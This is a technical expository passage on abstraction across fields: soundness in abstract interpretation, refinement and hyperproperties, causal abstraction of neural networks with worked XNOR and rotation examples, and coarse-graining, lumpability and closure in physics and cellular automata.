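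Two functions connect the values with their descriptions. The abstraction function α sends a set of values to the most precise description that covers it, and the concretisation function γ sends a description to the set of all values that fit it. If the descriptions are intervals, α sends {−1, 0, 2} to [−1, 2], and γ sends [−1, 2] to the set of all numbers from −1 to 2, including many not in the original set.

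Let F be an operation in the program and F♯ its counterpart on descriptions. The analysis is sound if, for every description a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

Soundness means that if an input fits a, then the output fits F♯(a). The analysis may include values that never occur, but it includes every value that does. Completeness is stricter and requires α(F(X)) = F♯(α(X)) for every set X, which is the commuting condition applied to sets of values. Soundness alone gives a one-sided relation like refinement. *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) treats the abstract run as the specification and the real runs as the implementation.

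A small neural network shows how an analysis can be sound but imprecise. The ReLU function returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval analysis proceeds as follows:

- x lies in [−1, 1],
- each ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and
- the difference lies in [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1].

An interval records only the range of each term, so the analysis loses the fact that the two terms are equal. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem and shows that it also affects estimates of gradients. The result [−1, 1] still proves that the output never exceeds 2, but the analysis raises a false alarm if we need to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5.

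More detailed descriptions reduce the problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) keeps formulas in terms of the inputs for as long as the network behaves linearly. If x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x, and the method correctly finds that x − x = 0. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU is not linear, so the method switches to ordinary intervals and again returns [−1, 1]. Splitting the range at 0 and analysing each half separately gives the exact answer, but a large network may need very many splits.

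### What refinement preserves

If a program refines a specification, each of its runs is one that the specification allows. Any property shared by all the allowed runs therefore holds for all the program's runs too. For example, if a specification never allows the system to write to the network after reading a file, a program that refines it can't do so either. Refinement preserves every property that we can check on each run separately, which *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls a trace property.

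Some important properties, which Clarkson and Schneider call hyperproperties, concern several runs at once. A trace property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system has a hyperproperty if its whole set of runs belongs to the hyperproperty. A refinement of a specification can lack a hyperproperty that the specification has.

Suppose a system stores a secret bit, and its specification allows it to output 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. The program outputs the secret.

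| Secret | Output | Does the specification allow it? | Can the program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

The specification allows both of the program's runs, so the program refines it. Under the specification, the output can be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, but anyone who sees the program's output learns the secret. No single run shows the fault, since an output of 1 is acceptable when the secret is 1. The fault appears only when we compare that run with the one in which the secret is 0. Morgan (2009) calls this kind of failure the "Refinement Paradox".

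Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves a hyperproperty exactly when removing runs from a system can never make the property false. The independence property above fails this test. It requires that if the system can output 1 with one value of the secret, it can also output 1 with the other, and a refinement may remove the runs that output 1 with the other value.

A stricter property, observational determinism, passes the test. It requires that any two runs that look the same to an outside observer at the start continue to look the same, whatever the secrets are. Only a pair of runs can violate this requirement, and removing runs cannot create a new pair. But the specification in the example lacks this property, because it allows two different outputs. To guarantee secrecy through ordinary refinement, we would need a specification that fixes the output without using the secret.

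Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, note that standard compiler optimisations can weaken a program's security even when they preserve its inputs and outputs. For example, a compiler may delete the step that overwrites a password in memory after its last use, because the program never reads that memory again. CompCert's definition of behaviour leaves out running time, so its theorem does not rule out a compiled program that reveals a secret by taking longer for some values than for others.

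The same distinction applies to claims that an output "does not depend on X". Suppose a bank's specification allows a model to either approve or refuse any applicant with a middling income. A model that approves these applicants in one postcode and refuses them in another satisfies the specification in every case, but its decision depends on the postcode. To show that a model's decision does not depend on the postcode, we have to compare runs in which only the postcode is changed.

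One way to do this is to run two copies of the system side by side. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any safety hyperproperty whose violations each involve at most k runs is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies run together. For the bank's model, we would give both copies the same income but different postcodes and prove that their outputs never differ. Plain interval analysis may be too weak for this proof. If the model ignores the postcode and computes ReLU(x) from a scaled income x, the difference between the two copies is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and the analysis again returns [−1, 1] instead of 0.

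## What does causal abstraction require?

Causal abstraction requires the simple model to predict what happens when we change a variable inside the detailed system. Refinement compares only what an observer can see, so the counter of 1s refines the XNOR circuit even though the counter never computes B2 (whether the second pair matches). To show that the circuit is a causal abstraction of the counter, we would have to find B2 in the counter, override it, and check that the answer changes as the circuit predicts.

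### Translating interventions

A hard intervention, the simplest kind, fixes one or more variables at chosen values. If i is an intervention on a model L, then L_i is the altered model, and Run(L_i) is the full list of values that its variables take when it runs.

The abstraction map τ translates states, so we also need a map ω that translates interventions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call H an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that we admit,

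τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

This is the commuting condition with interventions in place of time steps. Intervening on L, running it and abstracting the result must give the same values as translating the intervention to H and running H. The original definition compares probability distributions, because the inputs may be random. The equation above is the deterministic version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use.

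The condition can fail for quantities that seem natural. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that changed patients' diets gave conflicting results. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that the total combines LDL, which raises the risk, with HDL, which lowers it. Suppose the risk is LDL minus HDL, in arbitrary units. A diet that sets LDL to 3 and HDL to 1 gives a risk of 2, while one that sets LDL to 1 and HDL to 3 gives −2. The total is 4 in both cases. If ω maps both diets to "set total cholesterol to 4", no high-level model can predict both results.

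Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, so that it corresponds to something a person could do. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend or equal the other's. For example, suppose X1 is normally 1 and the high-level variable is Y = X1 + X2. Fixing X2 at 0 makes Y equal 1, and fixing X1 at 0 as well makes Y equal 0. Translating these as "fix Y at 1" and "fix Y at 0" breaks the order condition, because the second intervention extends the first but their translations contradict each other.

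Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions we admit. Suppose W1 and W2 are random inputs, Z1 = W1 + 3W2 and Z2 = 2W1. Then Z1 + Z2 = 3(W1 + W2), so the average of the Zs is three times the average of the Ws. A model that contains only the two averages is an exact transformation, provided that we always fix both Ws together or both Zs together. If we could fix W1 alone, the average of the Ws would still vary with W2, and no hard intervention on the average has that effect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for n Ws and m Zs. If each W contributes the same total amount a to the Zs, the average of the Zs is an/m times the average of the Ws, plus noise. (The published theorem omits the n.)

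An exact transformation can also replace a many-step process with a description of the state it settles into. Suppose that at each step, the temperature in each of two rooms becomes 1 plus half the other room's previous temperature. Both rooms settle at 2. The equations X = 1 + Y/2 and Y = 1 + X/2, where X and Y are the two temperatures, have the same solution. If a heater holds the first room at 4 throughout, the second settles at 3, and replacing the first equation with X = 4 also gives Y = 3. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that such a transformation is exact for linear processes in which the difference between any two states shrinks at every step, as long as each intervention holds its variables fixed at all times.

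### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition is too permissive. If two unrelated models each have a fixed input, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other, because τ can map every state of one to the single state that the other reaches.

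In their second example, both models have the same two variables, X1 and X2. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second the two are independent. The first model allows only interventions on X1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. τ changes nothing, and ω translates "fix X1 at 1" as "fix X1 and X2 at 1". The equation holds in both directions, although X1 affects X2 only in the first model.

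Beckers and Halpern's first stricter notion, uniform transformation, requires every probability distribution over the low-level inputs to have a distribution over the high-level inputs that makes the equation hold. It still accepts the example with X1 and X2. Their next notion, τ-abstraction, excludes both examples. Every high-level state must be the image of some low-level state, which rules out the unrelated models unless they are trivial. Each setting of the low-level inputs must correspond to a setting of the high-level inputs for which the equation holds. Finally, τ determines ω, so we can no longer choose ω freely. To translate an intervention, we list all the low-level states that agree with it and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation fixes those variables at those values. Otherwise the intervention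 has no translation, and we may not admit it.

For instance, suppose 99 people vote, and the high-level model records only the number of votes in favour in each of three groups of 33. Fixing all the votes in a group fixes its count, but fixing a single vote in favour leaves the count anywhere from 1 to 33, so that intervention has no translation. In the example with X1 and X2, τ changes nothing, so ω must translate "fix X1 at 1" as itself. That intervention affects X2 in the first model but not in the second, so the equation fails.

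A τ-abstraction may still hold only because we admitted a convenient set of interventions. Strong abstraction removes this freedom. The equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and every possible high-level intervention must be the translation of a low-level one. Beckers and Halpern give examples that fail each requirement:

- **Energy:** Let τ compute an object's kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh, from its mass, speed and height. Fixing only the mass still allows every combination of the two energies, so the rule translates it as doing nothing. But doubling the mass doubles both energies. The energy model is a τ-abstraction if every intervention fixes all three quantities, but it is not a strong abstraction.
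- **Pixels:** Suppose the high-level model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a 100 × 100 image. The halves overlap, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. We therefore can't set the upper count to 5,000 and leave the left count free. This model is a τ-abstraction if we always set both counts together, but it is not a strong abstraction either.

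Constructive abstraction adds the requirement that each high-level variable depend on its own separate group of low-level variables. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, and the high-level model omits them. Beckers and Halpern give no example of a strong abstraction that is not constructive, and they conjecture that the two notions coincide apart from minor technical conditions. The grouping is still useful in practice because it shows which low-level variables to examine for each high-level variable.

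### A network that implements the XNOR circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that has the XNOR circuit as a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values, written as a row, by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are:

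```
W1 =  1  -1   0   0     W2 =  1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
     -1   1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
      0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1           -0.99
      0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

(The published text gives the last two weights as +0.99, but the network works only with −0.99. The formula for a similar network by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues has the negative sign.)

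The first two neurons of the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). At most one of them is positive, and their sum is p = |x1 − x2|. The other two do the same for the second pair, with sum q = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output is therefore

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)),

and we read y = 0 as "yes" and any positive y as "no". With inputs of 0 or 1, there are four cases to check.

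| Example input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output y | Network's answer | Circuit (B1, B2, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |

In the last row, the sum before the final ReLU is −1.98. With the printed weights, it would be +1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no".

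The table shows that the network and the circuit give the same answers, but constructive abstraction also requires them to agree under interventions. We match B1 to the first two neurons of the first hidden layer, and set B1 = 1 when those neurons have equal values. We match B2 to the other two neurons in that layer in the same way, and C to the output. We leave the second hidden layer unmatched.

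Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, so the network answers "no". We now replace the values of the third and fourth neurons with the values they take on the input 1, 1, 0, 0, which are both 0. Then p and q are both 0, and the answer becomes "yes". The circuit gives the same answer when we fix B2 at 1. This works in general because the later layers depend only on p and q. For binary inputs, p is 0 when B1 is 1 and 1 when B1 is 0, and q is related to B2 in the same way. If we give either group, or both, any values that it takes on a binary input, the network computes one of the four outputs in the table, and the circuit agrees. (Values that no binary input produces can break the match.)

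Fixing whole groups also matters. Suppose the first pair's neurons are both 0, so B1 is 1, and we fix only the first neuron at 1. The neurons now differ, so B1 changes to 0. But under Beckers and Halpern's rule, this intervention translates as doing nothing, because the second neuron could still equal the first or differ from it, so the network fails their definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard use "constructive abstraction" in a looser sense that admits only interventions on whole groups, and the network passes.

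Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that we can break any such map into three steps. Here, we drop the second hidden layer, then merge the neurons in each group into one variable, and finally merge each variable's values until only 0 and 1 remain.

### Rotated activations

Trained networks rarely have this layout. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping each quantity in its own neurons, and a single neuron often helps encode several quantities. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers found no suitable groups of neurons in the network trained on hierarchical equality and could match it to the tree-structured algorithm only after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

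Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a two-neuron example of what a rotation does. A network receives two bits, x1 and x2, and computes whether both are 1. Its hidden layer stores the two bits rotated by 20°:

- y1 = 0.940 x1 + 0.342 x2
- y2 = −0.342 x1 + 0.940 x2

The output neuron in effect reverses the rotation, adds the two bits and checks whether the sum is 2. It does this by computing 1.282 y1 + 0.598 y2.

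| x1, x2 | y1 | y2 | 1.282 y1 + 0.598 y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.940 | −0.342 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.342 | 0.940 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.282 | 0.598 | 2 | 1 |

The obvious high-level model stores the first bit as P1 and the second as P2, and outputs 1 when both are 1. Matching P1 to the first neuron and P2 to the second fails under intervention, even though we can read both bits from either neuron, since each neuron has a different value on every input. Suppose the input is 0, 1 and we set the first neuron to 1.282, its value on the input 1, 1. The high-level model has P1 = 1 and P2 = 1, so it outputs 1. But the network computes 1.282 × 1.282 + 0.598 × 0.940 = 2.20 instead of 2, so it outputs 0. The opposite matching fails in a similar way.

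To change only x1, we first reverse the rotation to recover x1 and x2. We then set x1 to 1 and rotate the result again, which changes the activations of both neurons. They become 1.282 and 0.598, the normal activations for the input 1, 1, and the network outputs 1 as predicted.

An alignment map φ is an invertible recoding of this kind, which turns L into an equivalent model φ(L) with different variables. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of φ(L) for some φ in a chosen class, such as rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of implementation but do not specify which class of maps to allow. Researchers usually learn φ from data.

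A hard intervention on φ(L) is generally not a hard intervention on L. In the rotated network, fixing x1 in the hidden layer overrides one combination of the neurons but leaves the other to vary with the input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore allow operations that modify a variable's function instead of replacing it with a constant. They require that, as with hard interventions, the order doesn't matter when two operations target different variables, and the later one cancels the earlier when they target the same variable. For example, one operation might fix the tens digit of the number a function computes, and another the units digit. We can apply these in either order, and fixing the tens digit again replaces its earlier value. Flipping a bit does not qualify, because two flips restore the original value, whereas the second flip alone would change it.

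The recoding can also mix variables in more complicated ways than a rotation does. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard take a circuit that never computes B2 separately and recode it into the XNOR circuit. They ask whether we would really want to say that the original circuit implements the XNOR algorithm.

### Approximate abstraction

The definitions so far are all-or-nothing, but real systems rarely match a simple model exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure how far apart the two sides of the equation are. They compute the distance between the abstracted low-level result and the high-level prediction for each input and each admitted intervention, and take the largest. If the inputs of the two models can correspond in several ways, they use the correspondence that makes this largest distance smallest. H is an approximate abstraction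 with tolerance α if the resulting distance is at most α. With α = 0, the definition reduces to τ-abstraction.

Worst-case error can be too strict a test, because there may be strange ways to carry out an ordinary high-level intervention. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's average temperature, which could be done by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, though a heater with a fan almost never does this. Suppose a high-level model predicts that a person in the room feels its average temperature. In 99 cases out of 100, the heater brings the whole room to 20 °C. In the remaining case, it leaves the person's half at 60 °C and the other half at −20 °C, which also average 20 °C, so the prediction is wrong by 40 degrees. The average error is 0.4 degrees, so with a tolerance of 1 degree the model passes on average but fails in the worst case.

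Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over the ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely they are, but still takes the worst case over the high-level interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the user choose any probability distribution over interventions and any summary of the resulting scores. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for neural networks, is an average of this kind. It is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

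An average depends heavily on which cases are common. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, and we test it on objects drawn at random from 100 kinds. Each pair matches only 1% of the time, so both pairs differ in 98.01% of inputs and both match in 0.01%. The network answers yes in both cases, so the description "always answers yes" agrees with it on 98.02% of inputs. If we instead choose inputs so that each pair matches half the time, agreement falls to 50%. A worst-case measure gives the same result under both ways of choosing inputs, because the description is wrong on some inputs in each.

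The abstraction map τ can also magnify errors. In the hand-built network, an output of 0 means "yes" and 0.01 means "no", so an error of 0.01 can reverse the answer. If we count the distance between "yes" and "no" as 1, τ has made the error 100 times larger. Beckers and colleagues prove that if H is an exact abstraction of one low-level model, and that model is within α of another, then H is an approximate abstraction of the other with tolerance kα, where k is the most that τ magnifies the differences between the two low-level models.

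### Choices left to the user

Two people can apply these definitions correctly to the same network and reach different conclusions, because the definitions do not specify the high-level variables, the allowed interventions, the class of alignment maps or the tolerance.

Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Suppose a bird pecks at anything red. One model of the bird might have a variable for whether the target is red, and another might distinguish crimson from scarlet. Both can predict every peck. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point to a view in philosophy that favours the first model, because the claim that crimson made the bird peck falsely suggests that scarlet would not have. This argument is about what makes a good explanation, which the equation for exact transformation does not determine.

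The interventions we admit determine how much the equation tests. If we admit only changes to the inputs, and the high-level model has only inputs and an output, abstraction reduces to agreement in behaviour. Admitting more interventions makes the test harder, but some of them may put the system in states it never reaches on its own. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the view that computation requires representation. On that view, we might admit only interventions on parts of the system that represent something.

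Most work on language models assumes that linear alignment maps are enough. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, though they cited small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a non-linear code. Allowing only linear maps would miss the variables in such a network, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a reason not to drop the restriction altogether.

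The tolerance affects whether we can say that a network makes a mistake. Suppose a network behaves like the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as a match. With zero tolerance, the network implements a modified circuit with that exception built in, rather than the XNOR circuit, and by the modified circuit's standard it has made no error. With some tolerance, we can say that the network implements the original circuit but misrepresents that pair, which would also explain its wrong answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler description may sometimes explain more, even though it is less accurate.

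## What does coarse-graining in physics require?

A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, but its volume and temperature are enough to predict how its pressure will change when we heat it. Coarse-graining requires such summary quantities, or the groups of states that replace the detailed ones, to follow their own laws, so that we can predict them without information from the level below. This property is called closure. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) uses a similar test for emergence, which requires a many-to-one map to a simpler theory that still makes good predictions after most of the detail is gone.

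### Discarded detail returns as memory and noise

Most summaries are not closed. Suppose x is the temperature of the air in a room, y is the temperature of its walls, and each hour

- x_{t+1} = 0.5 x_t + 0.5 y_t
- y_{t+1} = 0.2 x_t + 0.8 y_t

If we measure only the air, we can use the second equation to eliminate the walls from the first:

x_{t+1} = 0.5 x_t + 0.1 (x_{t−1} + 0.8 x_{t−2} + 0.64 x_{t−3} + …) + 0.5 × 0.8^t × y_0.

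The air's next temperature now depends on its past temperatures, because the walls absorbed heat from it at those times. It also depends on the walls' starting temperature y_0, which we don't know and have to treat as random.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, named after two physicists, does the same for systems in general. If Z is the summary quantity, its equation has the form

dZ/dt = D(Z(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s, Z(t−s)) ds + F(t).

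D is the effect of the current value, K determines how much the value from s units of time ago still matters, and F is the contribution of everything else. *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems* (2016) explains that F is often interpreted as noise from uncertain initial conditions, and that K and F are related. In the room, for example, the factor 0.8 determines how quickly both the memory and the noise fade.

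This equation is exact, but F still depends on the hidden details, so it is not yet a law for Z alone. *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2018) explains that we get a closed approximation only by replacing F with a random process that has similar statistics. Simple laws work best when the hidden variables change much faster than the ones we keep, because the memory then fades quickly.

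### Lumpability

In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The chain is lumpable if this remains true after we group its states. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition. One of their examples, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) repeats, is the weather in the Land of Oz, with rain and snow grouped as "bad" weather. Here is a similar chain with different numbers:

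| Today | Fine tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Snow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Grouping states requires all states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each group. Rain and snow both lead to fine weather with probability 0.3 and to bad weather with probability 0.7, so the grouping works. The grouped chain has the rows (0.6, 0.4) for fine weather and (0.3, 0.7) for bad.

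This is the commuting condition applied to probabilities. If today is equally likely to be fine or rainy, one step gives (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), which becomes (0.45, 0.55) after grouping. Grouping first gives (0.5, 0.5), and one step of the grouped chain also gives (0.45, 0.55).

If the last row is changed to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), fine weather follows snow with probability 0.5 but follows rain with probability 0.3, so the condition fails. If we know that it rained on Monday and then hear only whether each day was fine or bad, the chance of fine weather on Tuesday is 0.3. If Tuesday is bad, the chance for Wednesday is 0.36, and if Wednesday is bad too, the chance for Thursday is 0.38. The forecast depends on how long the bad weather has lasted, so the grouped process has a memory.

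If Monday was fine instead, the grouped process is a Markov chain whose transition matrix has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Fine weather leads to rain and snow with equal probability, and the two remain equally likely as long as the weather stays bad. The chance of fine weather after any bad day is therefore 0.4, the average of 0.3 and 0.5.

A chain is strongly lumpable if the grouped process is Markov, with the same probabilities, for every starting distribution. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives Kemeny and Snell's theorem that their condition is necessary and sufficient for strong lumpability. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) defines a chain as weakly lumpable if the grouped process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. The original weather chain is strongly lumpable, but the changed one is only weakly lumpable.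 The changed chain's forecast of 0.4 is wrong whenever we know that rain is more likely than snow, or when something has forced it to snow.

### Causal states and three kinds of closure

Many processes are not Markov chains, so we need a definition of closure that allows for memory. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, base theirs on causal states. Two past histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A series of fair coin flips has one causal state, because no history helps to predict the next flip. The weather chain has three, because the three rows of its table differ. (Researchers have looked for closely related "belief states" inside transformers.)

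The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine of a process, which is the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its entire past does. Let X be the detailed process and Z the high-level one. We can then build two machines for predicting Z:

- The **ε-machine** of Z groups histories of Z by what they imply about the future of Z.
- The **υ-machine** of Z groups histories of X by what they imply about the future of Z.

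If the υ-machine distinguishes cases that the ε-machine cannot, the low level contains information about the future of Z that Z lacks. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure. The last two columns apply them to the weather, assuming the chain has run long enough for its statistics to settle.

| Closure | Requirement | Original chain | Changed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | the past of X predicts the future of Z no better than the past of Z does | yes | no |
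| Causal | the ε-machine and υ-machine of Z are equivalent | yes | no |
| Computational | the causal state of X determines the causal state of Z | yes | yes |

In symbols, informational closure is I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), where I is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the changed chain, knowing whether bad weather is rain or snow improves the next day's forecast by about 0.015 bits on average.

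Rosas and colleagues prove three theorems for processes with discrete states and time steps whose statistics do not change over time.

**Informational and causal closure are equivalent.** The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the information X has about the future of Z. If the causal states of Z also keep all this information, they must make every distinction the υ-machine makes. They make no others, because they are also as coarse as possible.

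**Causal closure implies computational closure if Z at each moment depends only on X at that moment.** Two histories of X that give the same probabilities for X's future also give the same probabilities for Z's future, so the causal state of X determines the υ-machine's state. Under causal closure, the υ-machine's state is also the causal state of Z.

The theorem fails if Z can depend on the history of X. Suppose each day is wet or dry at random, and Z counts the days since the last wet one. The count predicts its own future as well as anything can, so it is causally closed. But the weather has only one causal state, which cannot determine the count. (The paper's own example, in which Z is the previous value of X, does not work, because the past of X then includes the next value of Z.)

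**Closure corresponds to lumpability of the causal states.** If Z is computationally closed, the causal states of X are weakly lumpable, and any weakly lumpable grouping of them gives a computationally closed level. Informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability in the same way if the ε-machine of X can get from any causal state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. The step from closure to lumpability again requires that Z depend only on the current X.

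The last theorem lets researchers use existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings to look for closed levels. The main obstacle is that the ε-machine of a large system is hard to estimate from data.

Computational closure does not imply causal closure because it requires only that the high-level theory be a simplified version of the low-level one. The simplification may leave out a distinction that affects the high level, such as rain versus snow in the changed chain. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example with four states, where A contains states 1 and 2, and B contains states 3 and 4. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin flips. It has a single causal state, so it is computationally closed, yet anyone who knows the detailed state can predict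 the next letter with certainty. (The published text has states 1 and 4 leading to A, but its matrix gives 1 and 3.)

A causally closed level can still be uninteresting. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is causally closed, because nothing else helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat levels with equivalent ε-machines as performing the same computation, which makes noise equivalent to a description that never changes.

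### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, one of Rosas and colleagues' case studies, describes a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, we choose one of n molecules at random and move it to the other chamber with probability q. The detailed state specifies which chamber each molecule is in, and the high-level state is the number of molecules in the left chamber.

Suppose three of four molecules are on the left. Whichever three they are, the number on the left falls with probability 3q/4 and rises with probability q/4. The same argument works for any number of molecules, so the chain is strongly lumpable. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the number on the left is also causally and computationally closed. For 40 molecules, we can replace about a trillion detailed states with 41 and still simulate this number exactly.

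The result depends on the molecules being interchangeable. If one molecule moves only half as often as the others when chosen, the probability that the number falls from three is 0.625q when that molecule is on the left and 0.75q when it is on the right, so the number is no longer closed. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* derives a general condition under which the symmetries of a chain make it lumpable, and *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) relates informationally closed levels to symmetries.

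### When closure allows conclusions about control

According to Rosas and colleagues, causal closure describes the effects of interventions only if the low level is fully observed or, equivalently, if the probabilities that describe it stay correct when we intervene. Otherwise, it is only about prediction. For example, a barometer's readings might predict its later readings as well as any other recorded data could. But if the data leave out the air pressure, it does not follow that moving the needle by hand would change the later readings.

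Summaries can easily omit this condition. For example, *Emergence* (2025), a review, describes causal closure as being able to control a system at the high level without knowing anything about the low level, which is correct only if the condition holds. For a neural network, we could meet the condition by recording everything that affects the later computation, but recording a few neurons would generally support only claims about prediction.

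*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways to score a high-level explanation across ten systems, including gas particles described by gas laws, diffusing heat and a model of a magnet. It also reported six controlled tests in which a wrong explanation either looked identical to the right one under observation or failed only under particular interventions. No observational or information-theoretic score consistently distinguished the wrong explanation from the right one.

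Two versions of a new score, the Causal Abstraction Error, were the only ones to pass all six tests. Computing it involves intervening on the low-level variables, comparing the results with the high-level predictions, and also disturbing variables that the explanation treats as irrelevant. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems, though the gas needed more.

### Renormalisation as a commuting diagram

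Renormalisation is a set of methods physicists use to work out how a theory changes as they describe a system at larger scales. Rosas and colleagues interpret computational closure in these terms by treating the ε-machine of a process as its theory:

```
                     find the ε-machine
  detailed data X  ---------------------->  theory of X
        |                                        |
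  coarse-grain                             coarse-grain
    the data                                the theory
        v                                        v
   coarse data Z   ---------------------->  theory of Z
                     find the ε-machine
```

If Z is computationally closed, coarse-graining the data and deriving a new theory from them gives the same result as coarse-graining the theory we already have.

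Without closure, the theory of the coarse data can be more complicated than the theory of the original data. Suppose a chain has three states. From a or b, it moves to a, b or c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and from c the probabilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The chain has only two causal states, because a and b have the same future. Suppose we can see only whether the chain is in a. After it leaves a, the chance of returning at the next step is 0.30. If it has not returned, the chance falls to 0.24, then 0.22, and keeps falling, because the chain is increasingly likely to be in c. Each length of absence is a separate causal state, so the theory of the coarse data has infinitely many states, and no grouping of the original two can produce it.

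### Coarse-graining cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tried to coarse-grain all of them. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a map P from each block to a single cell of a simpler automaton. They required the commuting condition to hold exactly, with one step of the simpler automaton for every N steps of the original.

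Under rule 128, for example, a cell is 1 at the next step exactly when it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Suppose P maps each block of two cells to 1 exactly when both cells are 1. After two steps, a block is all 1s exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. The blocks therefore also follow rule 128, with one block step for every two cell steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, a count they first published in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and 0–1 reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these rules only because their computing power was limited.

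Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for ways to coarse-grain one elementary rule into another using blocks of up to seven cells. They estimated that the older brute-force search would have taken about 10²⁷ years for blocks of seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six, but none for the 16 exceptions. It remained open whether those 16 can be coarse-grained at all.

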